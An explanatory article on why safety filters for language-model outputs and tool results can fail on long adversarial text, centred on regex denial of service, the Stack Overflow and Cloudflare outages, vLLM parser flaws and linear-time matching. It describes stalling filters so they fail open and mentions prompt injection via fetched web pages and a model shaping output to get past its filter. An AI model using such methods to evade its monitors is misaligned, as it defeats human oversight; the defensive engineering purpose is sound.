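# Reliability of safety filters that process long, adversarial model outputs

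## What a safety filter does and how it can fail on long outputs

A safety filter, which many developers call a guardrail, is software that reads text from a language model, or from a tool the model uses, and decides whether that text may pass. Developers place filters between a model and its users to stop private data, dangerous instructions or destructive commands, and between a tool and the model to stop hostile text from outside. The usual measure of a filter is its accuracy, meaning how often it blocks harmless text or misses harmful text. Reliability is a separate measure of whether the filter returns a verdict at all, does so in time to be useful, and covers the whole text. Even a filter that correctly judges every text it finishes reading can let harmful text through if it stops partway.

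### From text to verdict

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant how to clear a test database, and the model answers with three paragraphs and one command that deletes a table. The safety filter receives this answer either complete or in pieces as the model generates it. The answer arrives as bytes, perhaps in a data format that replaces line breaks and quotation marks with codes, so the filter must first decode it into the characters the user would see. It then checks those characters and returns "allow" or "block", and the application shows the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

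For the checking step, many filters use regular expressions (regexes), short formulas that each describe a set of strings. Cloud APIM's *Regex* documents a simple filter of this kind for prompts and model responses. The operator writes a deny list of patterns and, optionally, an allow list. A message passes only if it matches no pattern on the deny list and, when there is an allow list, at least one pattern on that list. One of the sample deny patterns matches any message that contains the words DROP and TABLE separated only by white space. If the model's command used those words, the filter would block the harmless answer above and return only the notice "message does not match regex". Cloud APIM documents no limit on the length of the message or the time the check may take.

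Tool results go through similar steps on their way to the model. Suppose the assistant is an agent, a model that acts through tools and reads what they return, and it fetches a web page with installation instructions. The filter receives the page first. Decoding takes more work here because a web page's source mixes visible text with markup, scripts and encoded blocks. The filter then checks for content the operator is worried about, such as commands addressed to the model, and the application either passes the page to the model or withholds it.

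### Patterns, classifiers and reasoning models

Hand-written patterns are the simplest kind of filter. A second example, *Regex Guardrails*, is part of a software library for calling language models. It assigns each pattern a severity, such as critical for a US social security number or low for a telephone number. Text fails if it contains a match at or above the operator's severity threshold, and passes with a warning if it contains only matches below it. According to the documentation, a check takes under ten milliseconds and doesn't call a model, but the length of the text checked isn't given. Patterns take little compute, and an operator can see exactly which one blocked a message. However, they match only what their author spelled out, so they usually miss paraphrases.

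A classifier is a trained model that maps a text to a label or a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic builds such classifiers into one of its commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, they can decline requests, and developers who call the model need code that handles a refusal and can optionally retry on another Claude model. Claude Mythos 5, which is in limited release only, offers the same capabilities without these classifiers. A classifier can recognise a dangerous instruction in wording that nobody foresaw. But it can read only a fixed amount of text at once, so a long output must be split into pieces, called windows.

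The most elaborate kind of filter is itself a language model, which reasons about how a written policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. Such a filter could tell a test database from a live one, which no list of forbidden words can do. The computation it needs depends on how much it reads and how much it writes while reasoning, and the text under review can influence both. Because it follows instructions in ordinary language, it may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is supposed to judge.

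An operator can chain these methods, running pattern matching first and sending doubtful cases to a reasoning model. This saves money on ordinary traffic, but every stage then has to handle long text.

### Who shapes the text

Users have a fair amount of control over the length and structure of a model's output. They can prompt it to repeat one character fifty thousand times or to copy a string exactly, although the model may refuse, stop early or miscount.

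Outsiders have more control over tool results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, file search, a command shell and computer use among the tools for the model of that name, and all of them can bring in text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. When an agent opens a web page, whoever runs the page chooses every character that the filter has to read. That person can also gain some influence over the model's output by planting instructions in the page, a technique called prompt injection.

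The model can also produce hard-to-filter text on its own. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase until they reach their length limit, and a model with a reason to get text past its filter could shape the text to do so. Even when nobody intends harm, a file of compressed program code with no line breaks can strain a filter as badly as a deliberate attack, and the filter cannot tell the two apart. Engineers therefore have to plan for the worst text that could arrive, whoever sends it.

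### How long "long" is

Developers measure length in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. For its Gemini models, Google equates one token with about four characters. The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once, including its own reply. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 may be input and up to 128,000 output. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for all four models it compares, including the cheapest. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists limits of 1,048,576 tokens of input and 65,536 of output for that model. Newer models have similar limits. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports one million tokens of context and 128,000 of output for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month.

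At four characters a token, the longest single reply from GPT-6 Astra is about 512,000 characters, and the longest input it accepts is about 3.7 million. This conversion is rough and varies with the model and the language. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's overview put a million tokens at 2.5 million characters for one Claude model and 3.4 million for another. Even so, a filter on model outputs should be able to handle hundreds of thousands of characters, and a filter on tool results should be able to handle millions.

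*Regex Guardrails* sets a default limit of 1,048,576 bytes. English text takes about one byte per character, so the longest reply would be well under the limit, but a tool result that filled the model's input would be more than three times the limit.

### Late, missing and partial verdicts

Long text can defeat an accurate filter in three ways. First, the verdict may come too late. Many applications stream a reply, showing it while the model is still writing, so if a "block" takes ten seconds, the user has already read the passage. Second, the filter may crash, run out of memory or hit a time limit, and return no verdict. Third, the filter may read only the first window of the text, find nothing wrong there, and return "allow" for the whole.

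Engineers often replace one of these failures with another without meaning to. Setting a time limit can turn a late verdict into a missing one, and shortening the text so that the filter finishes in time produces a verdict on only part of the output.

When a filter gives no verdict, it fails open if the surrounding system lets the output pass and fails closed if the system blocks it. The better choice depends on the harm the output could do and the harm a needless block would cause. Neither rule helps when the filter checks only part of an output and returns "allow", because the system gets no sign of the failure, such as the log entry a crash would leave.

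*Regex Guardrails* treats text over its length limit as a high-severity violation instead of silently truncating it. At the default threshold of medium, such a violation fails the text. According to the documentation, violations below the threshold only produce warnings. If this rule applies to length, an operator who raises the threshold to "critical" to reduce false alarms will also let over-long text through.

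### How cost grows with length

Whether a filter finishes in time depends more on how its work grows with the length of the text than on the speed of the machine. A step is one elementary operation, such as comparing two characters, and *n* is the number of characters in the text. In linear work, the filter handles each character a fixed number of times, so the number of steps grows in proportion to *n*. In quadratic work, the filter goes over the rest of the text again for every character, so the number of steps grows in proportion to *n*². In exponential work, each additional character doubles the number of steps, as happens when a program tries every combination of two choices per character.

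| Length of text | Linear (*n* steps) | Quadratic (*n*² steps) | Exponential (2ⁿ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 characters | 30 | 900 | about 1.1 billion |
| 1,000 characters | 1,000 | 1 million | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 100,000 characters | 100,000 | 10 billion | about 10³⁰¹⁰³ |

On a machine that performs 100 million steps per second, the exponential filter needs about 11 seconds for 30 characters and more than three centuries for 60, so a faster computer would not make it practical. The quadratic filter's slowness is easier to miss. It needs 0.01 seconds for 1,000 characters, so a developer who tests it on messages of that size will notice nothing. But it needs 100 seconds for 100,000 characters, about 44 minutes for the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra, and roughly a day and a half for a tool result of 3.7 million characters. The linear filter processes that same tool result in about 0.04 seconds.

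These are worst cases. The same filter may take linear time on almost every text that people write and quadratic time only on texts with a particular structure, so the problem can go unnoticed until someone looks for that structure.

### The algorithmic complexity attack

Crosby and Wallach (2003) named this kind of search in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* and showed how effective it is. The attacker finds input that drives an ordinary algorithm into its worst case, so that a message that takes little work to send takes a great deal of work to process. Their main target was the hash table, which files each item in one of many buckets according to a number computed from the item. When items are spread evenly, a lookup takes about the same short time however many items there are. If every item lands in one bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all the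 earlier ones, and the total work grows with the square of the number of items.

The two researchers used about an hour of computing time to find strings that collide in this way in two versions of Perl. They then loaded some 90,000 of the strings into each version. The older version took 6,506 seconds, almost two hours, to load the set built for it. The newer version, which computes its bucket numbers differently, loaded the same strings in under two seconds, so volume cannot explain the delay. At 24 characters each, the strings come to a little over two million characters, which would fit into the input of any of the 2026 models above. Doubling the number of strings would have quadrupled the work.

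The same method did less damage to the web cache Squid, whose time to process a batch of about 143,000 addresses rose from 10.55 minutes to 14.57. Crosby and Wallach conceded that this result was not conclusive. An attack does more damage when the attacker can push a larger share of the program's work into the worst case. With regular expressions, that share can be very large. The programming guide *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* lists regex implementations among the common targets, and attacks on them are called regular-expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

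Of the programs tested in the 2003 experiments, the one most like a safety filter was Bro, which watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. Like a filter, it has to keep up with whatever strangers send. Bro normally handled about 1,200 connection requests per second on the test machine, but only 24 per second when the requests were colliding ones. When the researchers sent it such packets at 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem carries, Bro fell behind. Its queue of waiting packets filled up, and the operating system began to discard new arrivals. While Bro worked through its backlog, it missed nearly all current traffic, and then the cycle repeated with an even longer chain of items to search. Bro never received 71 per cent of the packets in the more damaging of two runs at this rate, and 78 per cent in a run at ten times the rate. The absolute figures mean little now,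 because the hardware was slow even for its day and the researchers had shortened one of Bro's timeouts to speed up the tests. But the sequence of failure also applies to safety filters. Bro fell behind and then missed traffic, all without crashing, and Crosby and Wallach pointed out that an attacker could use the gap to slip a second attack past the monitor.

They described two defenses. A program can use algorithms whose worst case an attacker cannot trigger, or it can detect that it has run into the worst case and take corrective action. They also found programs in which a simple cap was already enough. The Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for quadratic work to matter. A name server by Dan Bernstein stopped a lookup after 100 comparisons and treated the item as absent from its cache. These caps did little harm because hardly any honest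 request has more than 100 header fields, and the name server could fetch again any item it wrongly treated as absent. A cap is harder to use in a safety filter, because honest outputs can run to hundreds of thousands of characters and a filter that stops halfway must still return a verdict.

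## Why some regular expressions take extremely long to match

A regular expression usually takes microseconds to check a message, but some patterns can take hours on a few dozen characters of text. This can happen even when the pattern looks simple and the text looks harmless. The cause is the matching method that Python, Java, JavaScript and several other languages have long used.

### The notation

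A letter or digit in a regex stands for itself, so the pattern `cat` matches those three letters wherever they occur. A dot stands for any one character, `\s` for any white-space character, and square brackets for one character out of a list, so `[0-9]` matches a single digit. A star (`*`) after an item allows any number of repetitions, including none. A plus sign allows one or more, and a question mark makes the item optional. Parentheses group several items so a star or plus applies to all of them together. `^` stands for the start of the text and `$` for its end, so `^[0-9]+$` matches a text made up only of digits.

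Some regular expressions take extremely long to match because stars and pluses can match a varying number of characters. In most engines they are greedy by default, which means they first match as many characters as they can and give some back only if the rest of the pattern then fails to match.

### Trying, failing and going back

Suppose an engine checks the text "aaab" against `^a*ab$`, which means any number of a's, then one more a, then a b, then the end. The `a*` first matches all three a's. The next item in the pattern is an `a`, but the next character is the b, so the attempt fails. The engine goes back to its last open choice, lets `a*` match only two a's, and tries again. This time the second `a` in the pattern matches the third a in the text, the `b` matches the b, and the text ends where the pattern does.

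A backtracking matcher follows one way of matching at a time and records the choices it has not yet tried. When it gets stuck, it returns to the most recent untried choice. It can report "no match" only when no untried choices are left.

In *SoK*, Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024) review 35 research papers on ReDoS and the regex engines of nine programming languages. They trace the backtracking method to a library by Henry Spencer and write that, for most patterns and texts, it is fast enough that nobody notices it. Backtracking also makes it easy to add convenient features, such as a pattern item that matches a repeat of earlier text. Maintainers of regex engines long accepted its bad worst case in return for these benefits. The main alternative, which Ken Thompson published in 1968, follows all the open choices at once and never goes back.

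### How ambiguity multiplies the paths

Bhuiyan and colleagues show the worst case with two short patterns, `a*a*` and `(aa*)*`. Both describe the same strings as `a*`, which is any number of a's. The text is a run of a's followed by a b. If the pattern has to cover the whole text, the b makes a match impossible, and the only question is how long the matcher takes to fail.

With the simple pattern `^a*$` and the text "aaab", the star first takes three a's, then two, then one, then none. Each time, the matcher checks whether the text ends there and finds that it doesn't. The matcher therefore makes four attempts, or *k* + 1 for a run of *k* a's followed by a b.

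In `^a*a*$`, both stars can match the same letters. Suppose the input is three a's followed by a different character. If the left star takes all three a's, the right star can only take none, which gives one attempt. If the left star takes two, the right star can take one or none, which gives two attempts. There are three attempts when the left star takes one a and four when it takes none, for a total of ten. A run of *k* a's leads to (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2 attempts, or about half the square of its length. Every attempt fails at the `$` check, but the matcher doesn't record where it has already failed, so it repeats the check at the same positions.

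The pattern `^(aa*)*$` is worse because one repetition sits inside another. The inner part matches a group of one or more a's, and the outer star allows any number of groups. The matcher can divide three a's into groups in four ways: 3, 2+1, 1+2 and 1+1+1. After those fail, it tries stopping early, which adds two ways of grouping two a's, one way for a single a, and one for none, making eight attempts in total. Between neighbouring a's, the matcher can either end a group or continue it, so each further a doubles the count, and a run of *k* a's takes 2ᵏ attempts.

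The times below assume 100 million attempts per second. They are on the low side, since one attempt takes several elementary steps.

| a's before the b | Attempts with `a*a*` | Time | Attempts with `(aa*)*` | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | under 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 10 microseconds |
| 20 | 231 | 2 microseconds | about 1 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | 496 | 5 microseconds | about 1.1 billion | 11 seconds |
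| 40 | 861 | 9 microseconds | about 1.1 trillion | 3 hours |
| 50 | 1,326 | 13 microseconds | about 1.1 quadrillion | 130 days |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 5 milliseconds | about 10³⁰¹ | no practical end |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 50 seconds | about 10³⁰¹⁰³ | no practical end |

If the text consists only of a's, all three patterns match at the first attempt, because the greedy star consumes every a and reaches the end of the text. Matching becomes slow only when it fails, because the matcher must then try all its remaining choices. This is a problem for a safety filter with a deny list, because most model outputs are harmless and nearly every pattern on the list ordinarily fails to match.

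The overlap is harder to see in patterns used in practice. A developer who wants to accept a list of lower-case words might write `^([a-z]+ ?)*$`, which matches any number of words, each followed by an optional space. Because the space is optional, the matcher can also split "harmless" into "harm" and "less", or into eight one-letter words. If a digit follows a long word, the matcher tries every such division before failing. The pattern `^[a-z]+( [a-z]+)* ?$` accepts the same lists, except the empty one, but requires a space between words. Each text can then be divided in only one way, so matching time grows linearly with the text's length. The two patterns look about equally complicated, so a reviewer cannot tell from their appearance which one is slow.

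### The cost of starting again at every position

So far the pattern had to match the whole text, but a filter more often searches for a match that can begin anywhere. A backtracking matcher does this by trying the pattern at each character in turn. If every attempt reads to the end of the text before failing, the matcher reads *n* characters, then *n* − 1, then *n* − 2, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2. This growth is quadratic even when the pattern has only one star and no ambiguity. For example, `^a*$` is harmless, but removing the `^` makes the search take quadratic time on a run of a's that ends in b.

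Finding every match in a text can also be slow, even in engines that don't backtrack. The iev.ee article *the quadratic problem nobody fixed*, by the developer of the regex engine RE#, gives the example of searching a text of only b's for `.*a|b`, where the vertical bar separates two alternatives. At each position the engine scans the rest of the text for an a, finds none, matches the single b, and moves on by one character. On input built to provoke this behaviour, RE# in its normal mode took 18 milliseconds for 5,000 characters and 1.8 seconds for 50,000, so ten times the length took a hundred times as long. If the time keeps growing this way, the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra, about 512,000 characters, would take around three minutes. A filter that only blocks replies can avoid the repeated scanning by stopping at the first match, but one that blacks out every telephone number in a reply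 has to find them all.

The slowdowns from ambiguity and restarting also multiply. A pattern with two overlapping stars takes time proportional to the square of the text's length from one starting position, and to the cube of the length when the matcher tries every position.

### Stack Overflow, July 2016

On 20 July 2016, the programming forum Stack Overflow was unavailable for 34 minutes. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) reproduces the company's explanation. The site used a regex to trim white space from the start and end of lines. The slow half of that regex behaves like `\s+$`, which matches one or more white-space characters followed by the end of the line. A user had posted code with a line containing about 20,000 consecutive white-space characters followed by a character that wasn't white space.

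Starting from the first space, the matcher read all 20,000 spaces, found another character where the end should have been, and failed. It then started from the second space and read 19,999, then from the third, and so on, for a total of 200,010,000 checks (the company printed a slightly lower figure). At 100 million checks per second, this takes two seconds. That would hardly matter if it happened once, but the post was on the list shown on the home page, so the servers repeated the work on every visit.

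The site's load balancer, the machine that spreads visitors over several servers, checked each server's health by requesting the home page. According to the extracts in *This Regular Expression Has Been Replaced With a Substring Function* (2016), the page no longer responded fast enough, so the load balancer took the servers out of service and the entire site went down. The engineers needed 10 minutes to find the cause, 14 to write a fix and 10 to install it, according to *When Regex Goes Wrong*. The fix replaced the regex with a function that extracts part of a string.

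The company pointed out that the growth was quadratic, not exponential, so this was not "classic catastrophic backtracking". Checking the pattern for nested stars would not have revealed the problem, and neither would testing it on posts of normal shape. Trimming white space is a common preprocessing step, so a filter can have this flaw even when every pattern on its deny list is sound.

### Cloudflare, July 2019

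Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors, had a more serious failure on 2 July 2019, caused by a filter on untrusted text. The company's web application firewall reads incoming requests and blocks those that match known forms of attack. A new rule against cross-site scripting, the planting of hostile code in web pages, used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network. For 27 minutes, visitors to websites behind Cloudflare saw error pages. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, recalls a colleague telling him during the incident that the company had lost 80 per cent of its traffic.

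Graham-Cumming reduces the critical part of the long rule to `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything. On the text "x=x", the first `.*` initially takes all three characters, leaving nothing for the equals sign. The matcher then backs up one character at a time, and the second `.*` can take whatever the first gives up. The matcher succeeds on its sixth attempt to match the equals sign. A debugging tool that also counts the moves between these attempts recorded 23 steps.

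| Text | Steps with `.*.*=.*` | Steps with `.*.*=.*;` |
|---|---|---|
| x= followed by 1 x | 23 | 90 |
| x= followed by 2 x's | 33 | not given |
| x= followed by 3 x's | 45 | not given |
| x= followed by 20 x's | 555 | 5,353 |
| 20 x's without an equals sign | 4,067 | not given |

For the texts with an equals sign, the counts in the middle column fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15 exactly, where *n* is the number of x's after the sign. If the formula holds for longer texts, 100,000 x's would take about 10 billion steps, or 100 seconds at the speed assumed above.

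The text without an equals sign is two characters shorter, yet the matcher takes seven times as many steps on it because it restarts from every position. With the sign present, the matcher succeeds from the first position after 253 attempts to place it. Without one, it fails from the first position and then from all the others, making 1,771 attempts in total. The version of the expression that ends in a semicolon takes many steps for the same reason, since it fails on every text in the table.

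Some developers try to fix such patterns with lazy stars, which take as few characters as possible and extend only when the rest of the pattern doesn't match. This helps a great deal when the text matches. Graham-Cumming reports that the lazy version of `.*.*=.*` took 11 steps whether one x or twenty followed the equals sign. But when the pattern also required a semicolon, which the text lacked, the lazy version still took 5,353 steps on the longer text. A lazy star only changes the order in which the matcher tries its choices, and the matcher must try all of them before a match fails.

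Cloudflare had several protections against a bad rule. One limited how much processor time a regex could use, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while revising the firewall to use less processor time. The regex engine, a backtracking library called PCRE, did not guarantee a limit on worst-case running time. Automated tests ran the new rule on a large collection of web requests to check that it blocked the hostile ones and passed the rest, but they did not check processor use. None of the requests triggered the rule's worst case, so the tests took no longer than usual. Cloudflare released its other software in stages, beginning with its own employees, but exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The new rule therefore reached every machine worldwide within seconds.

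Engineers had released the rule in a trial mode that recorded matches without blocking anything. This mode limits the damage from wrong results but doesn't prevent delays from slow matching, because the filter still has to run the pattern.

During the outage, the stuck firewall in effect blocked nearly all traffic, and the quickest remedy was to switch the whole firewall off. Cloudflare did this worldwide at 14:07, 25 minutes after the release, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later. The firewall stayed off until 14:52, so for about three quarters of an hour customers' websites received requests that it had not checked, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

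Afterwards Cloudflare restored the limit on processor time, inspected all 3,868 of its firewall rules by hand, and said it would measure every rule's performance in its tests. It also decided to release rules in stages except in emergencies, and to move to an engine with a guaranteed running time. Graham-Cumming considered changing engines the only real solution other than making the pattern more specific.

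### Tool-call parsers in vLLM

Both of those outages involved text that people or their browsers had sent to a website, but software for running language models contains the same kind of flaw in places where the text comes from the model. vLLM is a widely used open-source program that runs language models and answers requests to them. To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and the values to pass to it as ordinary text, and a component called a tool-call parser has to recognise this text and extract the parts. The parser reads the same output as a safety filter, often before the filter does, and a filter placed after it receives nothing to check while the parser is stuck.

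One of vLLM's parsers used a regex that contained repetitions inside repetitions, which can take extremely long to match. NVD's *CVE-2025-48887*, the flaw's record in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the affected versions as 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. The advisory, available in the open-source vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025), includes timings for increasingly long texts, none of which matched the regex.

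| Length of text | Time |
|---|---|
| 22 characters | under 0.0001 seconds |
| 38 characters | 0.001 seconds |
| 54 characters | 0.025 seconds |
| 70 characters | 0.52 seconds |
| 86 characters | 13.3 seconds |
| 102 characters | 319 seconds |

From 38 characters on, every 16 more characters made the match take 20 to 26 times as long. If that continued, a text of 118 characters would take over two hours. No practical limit on reply length could have prevented this, because a limit of a hundred characters would make the model useless.

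An attacker can't send such a text directly to the parser and has to get the model to write it. This is fairly easy with only a hundred characters, because a user can ask the model to repeat them. A stuck parser can also affect other users. The server may keep holding that conversation's intermediate results, usually in GPU memory, and a few stuck requests can use up memory that other conversations need.

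Version 0.9.0 contains a fix, but according to OSV's entry the new pattern may still cause problems, because its matching time, previously exponential, is now quadratic. The fix completely solves the problem for a reply of a hundred characters but may not for one of several hundred thousand.

A separate review of vLLM's code found more patterns of this kind, which OSV's *GHSA-j828-28rj-hfhp* (2025) lists with a severity of 4.3 out of 10. They received their own catalogue number only in June 2026, and that record, OSV's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026), places them in a second tool-call parser, in the part of the server that handles chat requests, and in a utility for LoRA, which adapts a model by adding a small set of weights. Version 0.9.0 fixed these as well. Whether an outsider's text can reach a pattern depends on where the pattern is, and the severity scores, all in the medium range, do not show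 how much harm an attacker could do in practice.

### Is ReDoS overrated?

Many software maintainers doubt that regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) is a serious threat, and some evidence supports them. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted about 400 catalogue entries for ReDoS flaws from 2014 to 2023 in six large collections of software packages, but they knew of no public description of an attack that had exploited one. Attackers who want to shut down a service still seem to prefer flooding it with traffic. Maintainers have formally disputed several of the catalogue entries. Engineers at GitHub rate the problem as "not particularly serious, but easy to create by accident", and one critic of the reports has called them "malicious noise".

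The review also criticizes the research. Of the thirteen studies that state an assumed input length, six assume 100,000 characters or more. Common web servers accept only about 8,000 characters in a request header, so an attacker often cannot deliver an input that long. Researchers also use different thresholds for what counts as a vulnerability, some 100,000 instructions and others 10 billion. Only seven of the studies simulated an attack on a complete system, and only one measured the effect on other users. Automatic scanners usually examine only the pattern, so they raise the same alarm whether the pattern is applied to messages from strangers or to a configuration file that only the owner can change.

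Many regex engines have also improved. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested 1,000 patterns that an analysis tool had flagged as slow, and found far fewer slow matches in current versions of several engines than in older ones. But even with the newer defences switched on, exponential cases persisted in Ruby and Java, and quadratic and similar cases persisted in Java and JavaScript. Python's standard engine had no defences and no built-in time limit. Much of the software for language models, including vLLM, is distributed as Python packages.

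There is good reason to ignore many scanner reports of slow regular expressions, because an attacker's text can't reach the patterns they flag. This doesn't apply to a safety filter, which exists to read untrusted text, so an attacker doesn't need to find a hidden route to its patterns.

The objection about length is weaker for model outputs than for web headers. A limit of 8,000 characters on a header doesn't apply to a reply that may run to 512,000, or to a web page that an agent fetches. At 100 million checks per second, a pattern as slow as Stack Overflow's takes one second for about 14,000 characters, which a model can write in some 3,500 tokens. The longest replies would take many minutes and the longest tool results many hours, and an attacker can put text of that length on a web page without having to get a model to produce it. Quadratic patterns are therefore worth fixing in a filter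 that accepts such texts, even though a developer of web forms might reasonably leave them alone.

Attacks also don't always require long inputs. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested ten software libraries with known flaws on small rented servers, sending 100 hostile requests per second for ten seconds. With one library, requests of 5,000 characters cut the server's capacity for other users to less than a tenth. With another, 25 characters were enough to shut the server down, while longer requests did no harm because the library rejected any text longer than about 60 characters before matching it. A third library had a high official severity score of 7.5 but hardly slowed down. These results support the maintainers' complaint that severity scores are a poor guide, but they also show that some of the flaws can be exploited with inputs of ordinary length.

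The lack of known attacks may mean that attackers have easier methods, as the review suggests, or that victims mistook the attacks for ordinary overload. Either way, we can infer little from it about accidents, such as Stack Overflow's outage, which began with a badly formatted question, and Cloudflare's, which began with a routine update. A language model that gets stuck repeating a space or a line of dashes could also accidentally produce text that takes extremely long to match.

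Bhuiyan and colleagues propose calling a pattern a vulnerability only if a realistic attack with modest bandwidth makes other users lose requests or wait extremely long. That test is sensible for a website, where a delay that affects only the sender is the sender's own problem. It is too lenient for a safety filter, because if the filter fails open, an attacker gains by stalling a single check, even if no other user is delayed.

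## Matching in time proportional to the length of the text

A linear-time matcher avoids the repeated attempts that can make backtracking slow. For a fixed pattern, the time it takes for one match grows at most in proportion to the length of the text, whatever the text contains. Most such matchers build on Ken Thompson's 1968 method.

### Following every possibility at once

Thompson's method first turns the pattern into a set of states, each representing a place in the pattern that a match could have reached. Two states are enough for `^(aa*)*$`, a pattern on which a backtracking matcher makes 2ᵏ attempts when the text is *k* a's followed by a b. In the state "between groups", the next a starts a new group, and the text may also end. In the state "inside a group", the matcher has read at least one a of the current group, and the next a continues it. Since a group can end after any a, the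 match could be in either state after each a.

The matcher reads the text once, from left to right, and keeps the set of states that the match could be in. At each character, it computes the next set from the current one. The steps for the text "aaab" are as follows.

| Text read so far | Possible states | Ways of dividing the a's into groups |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | between groups | 1 |
| a | inside a group, between groups | 1 |
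| aa | inside a group, between groups | 2 |
| aaa | inside a group, between groups | 4 |
| aaab | none | none |

The second a can continue the group that the first a opened or start a new one. Both possibilities lead to the state "inside a group", which the matcher records once, whereas a backtracking matcher follows the two possibilities separately from then on. Neither state allows the b, so the set becomes empty and the matcher reports no match. With 30 a's, it examines at most two states for each of 31 characters, or 62 in all, compared with the backtracking matcher's roughly 1.1 billion attempts.

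If two ways of matching have read the same text and reached the same state, any continuation that completes one also completes the other. The matcher can therefore merge them safely and pursue only one. Barrière and Pit-Claudel (2024) call this the uniform-futures property in *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions*. The property fails for backreferences, which must repeat earlier matched text, because the text they have to match depends on the route taken. Linear-time engines therefore leave them out.

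*Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) compares the two methods on patterns of *n* optional a's followed by *n* required ones, such as `a?a?a?aaa`, matched against a text of *n* a's. The text matches, but only when every optional a is skipped. A greedy backtracking matcher tries that combination last, after 2ⁿ − 1 others, and Perl took over sixty seconds on one of these texts. Backtracking can therefore be slow even when the match succeeds. At the time, only a few programs used Thompson's method, notably most versions of the search tools awk and grep.

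### Text length times pattern size

Let *n* be the length of the text and *m* the size of the pattern. Thompson's construction produces states and links between them, and the number of each grows in proportion to *m*. For each character, the matcher visits each state and follows each link at most once. To enforce this, it keeps one flag per state. It sets the flag on the first visit, drops any later path that reaches the same state, and clears all the flags before the next character. The match therefore takes at most about *n* × *m* steps.

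For a text of 100,000 characters and a pattern of size 50, that makes 5 million steps, or 0.05 seconds at 100 million steps per second. The longest reply from GPT-6 Astra, about 512,000 characters, would take a quarter of a second, and a tool result of 3.7 million characters would take just under two seconds. The sets never hold more than about *m* states, however long the text is.

To find matches that begin anywhere in the text, the matcher adds the pattern's starting state to the set each time it reads a character, so it doesn't have to restart the search at every position. On the 20,000 spaces that brought down Stack Overflow, this method would need about 40,000 steps instead of 200 million. The matcher only has to store the current set, so when a reply arrives in pieces, it can stop at the end of one piece and resume with the next without missing a match that spans the two.

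A filter that blacks out part of a text needs the position of the match, which takes more computation to find. For each path, the matcher keeps a record of where the parts of the match began and ended, and it copies the record whenever the path splits. Barrière and Pit-Claudel found that all the implementations they examined, including Google's RE2 library and the standard engine for the Rust language, copy the entire record. This raises the worst-case time to *n* × *m*², which is 250 million steps, or 2.5 seconds, in the example above. Storing only the changes to each record brings the time back to *n* × *m*, but the memory can then also grow to *n* × *m*. A filter that only allows or blocks text can avoid the extra time and memory by running the matcher without recording positions.

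### Automata, memoisation and derivatives

In the trace above, the matcher reached the same pair of states after every a. If a matcher stores each set of states it reaches, along with the set that follows for each character, it can look up the next set in a table instead of recalculating it. The finished table is a deterministic automaton, a machine with exactly one next state for each character. For `(aa*)*`, the table has only three entries: the starting set, the pair and the empty set. But *m* states can form up to 2ᵐ different sets, about 10¹⁵ for *m* = 50, so an engine can't always build the table in advance.

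RE2, which Cox announced in *Regular Expression Article #3* (2010), builds the table during the match. Each character adds at most one new set, and parts of the automaton that the text never reaches take up no memory. In *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful*, Turoňová, Holík and colleagues (2022) studied four engines of this type and drew up a simplified model of how they manage memory. In the model, the matcher stores the sets in a cache, which it empties and starts refilling whenever the cache exceeds its limit. If that happens too often, or if the matcher rarely finds the set it needs, it switches the cache off and calculates every step as Thompson's method does. Memory stays within the limit, but the time ranges from about *n* lookups to *n* × *m* steps depending on the text, so an attacker can still slow the matcher down.

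Another approach, memoisation, keeps backtracking but also records failures, which an ordinary backtracking matcher does not do. The matcher has a table with one entry for each combination of text position and state, and marks every combination it tries. If it reaches a marked combination again, it abandons that path. There are *n* × *m* combinations, so the time has the same bound as Thompson's method, but the memory also grows in proportion to *n* × *m*. The standard example needs 5 million entries, or 625 kilobytes at one bit each. The long tool result needs about 23 megabytes for each pattern, and a server that checks a hundred such results at once would need 2.3 gigabytes. According to Barrière and Pit-Claudel, the most advanced engines use memoisation only for small patterns and short texts. Ruby has used it by default since version 3.2. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that Ruby's developers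 chose to store every combination, although the researchers behind the technique had proposed a selective version that takes less memory.

.NET 7 added an engine that uses derivatives. The derivative of a pattern with respect to a character is the pattern that the rest of the text must match after that character. For `(aa*)*` and the character a, it is `a*(aa*)*`: any further a's in the current group, then any number of new groups. Taking the derivative with respect to a again gives two identical copies of this pattern as alternatives, which the engine can simplify to one. There is no derivative with respect to b, so the match fails. At the end of the text, the match succeeds if the remaining pattern can match the empty string. The distinct patterns correspond to the sets in a deterministic automaton. They can become just as numerous, so storing them involves the same trade-off between memory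 and repeated calculation.

| Method | Example | Worst-case time for one match | Memory that grows during the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of states | Go's standard engine | *n* × *m* | none, if positions aren't needed |
| Automaton built during the match | RE2 | *n* × *m*, often close to *n* | cache, up to a fixed limit |
| Memoised backtracking | Ruby 3.2 | *n* × *m* | *n* × *m* table entries |
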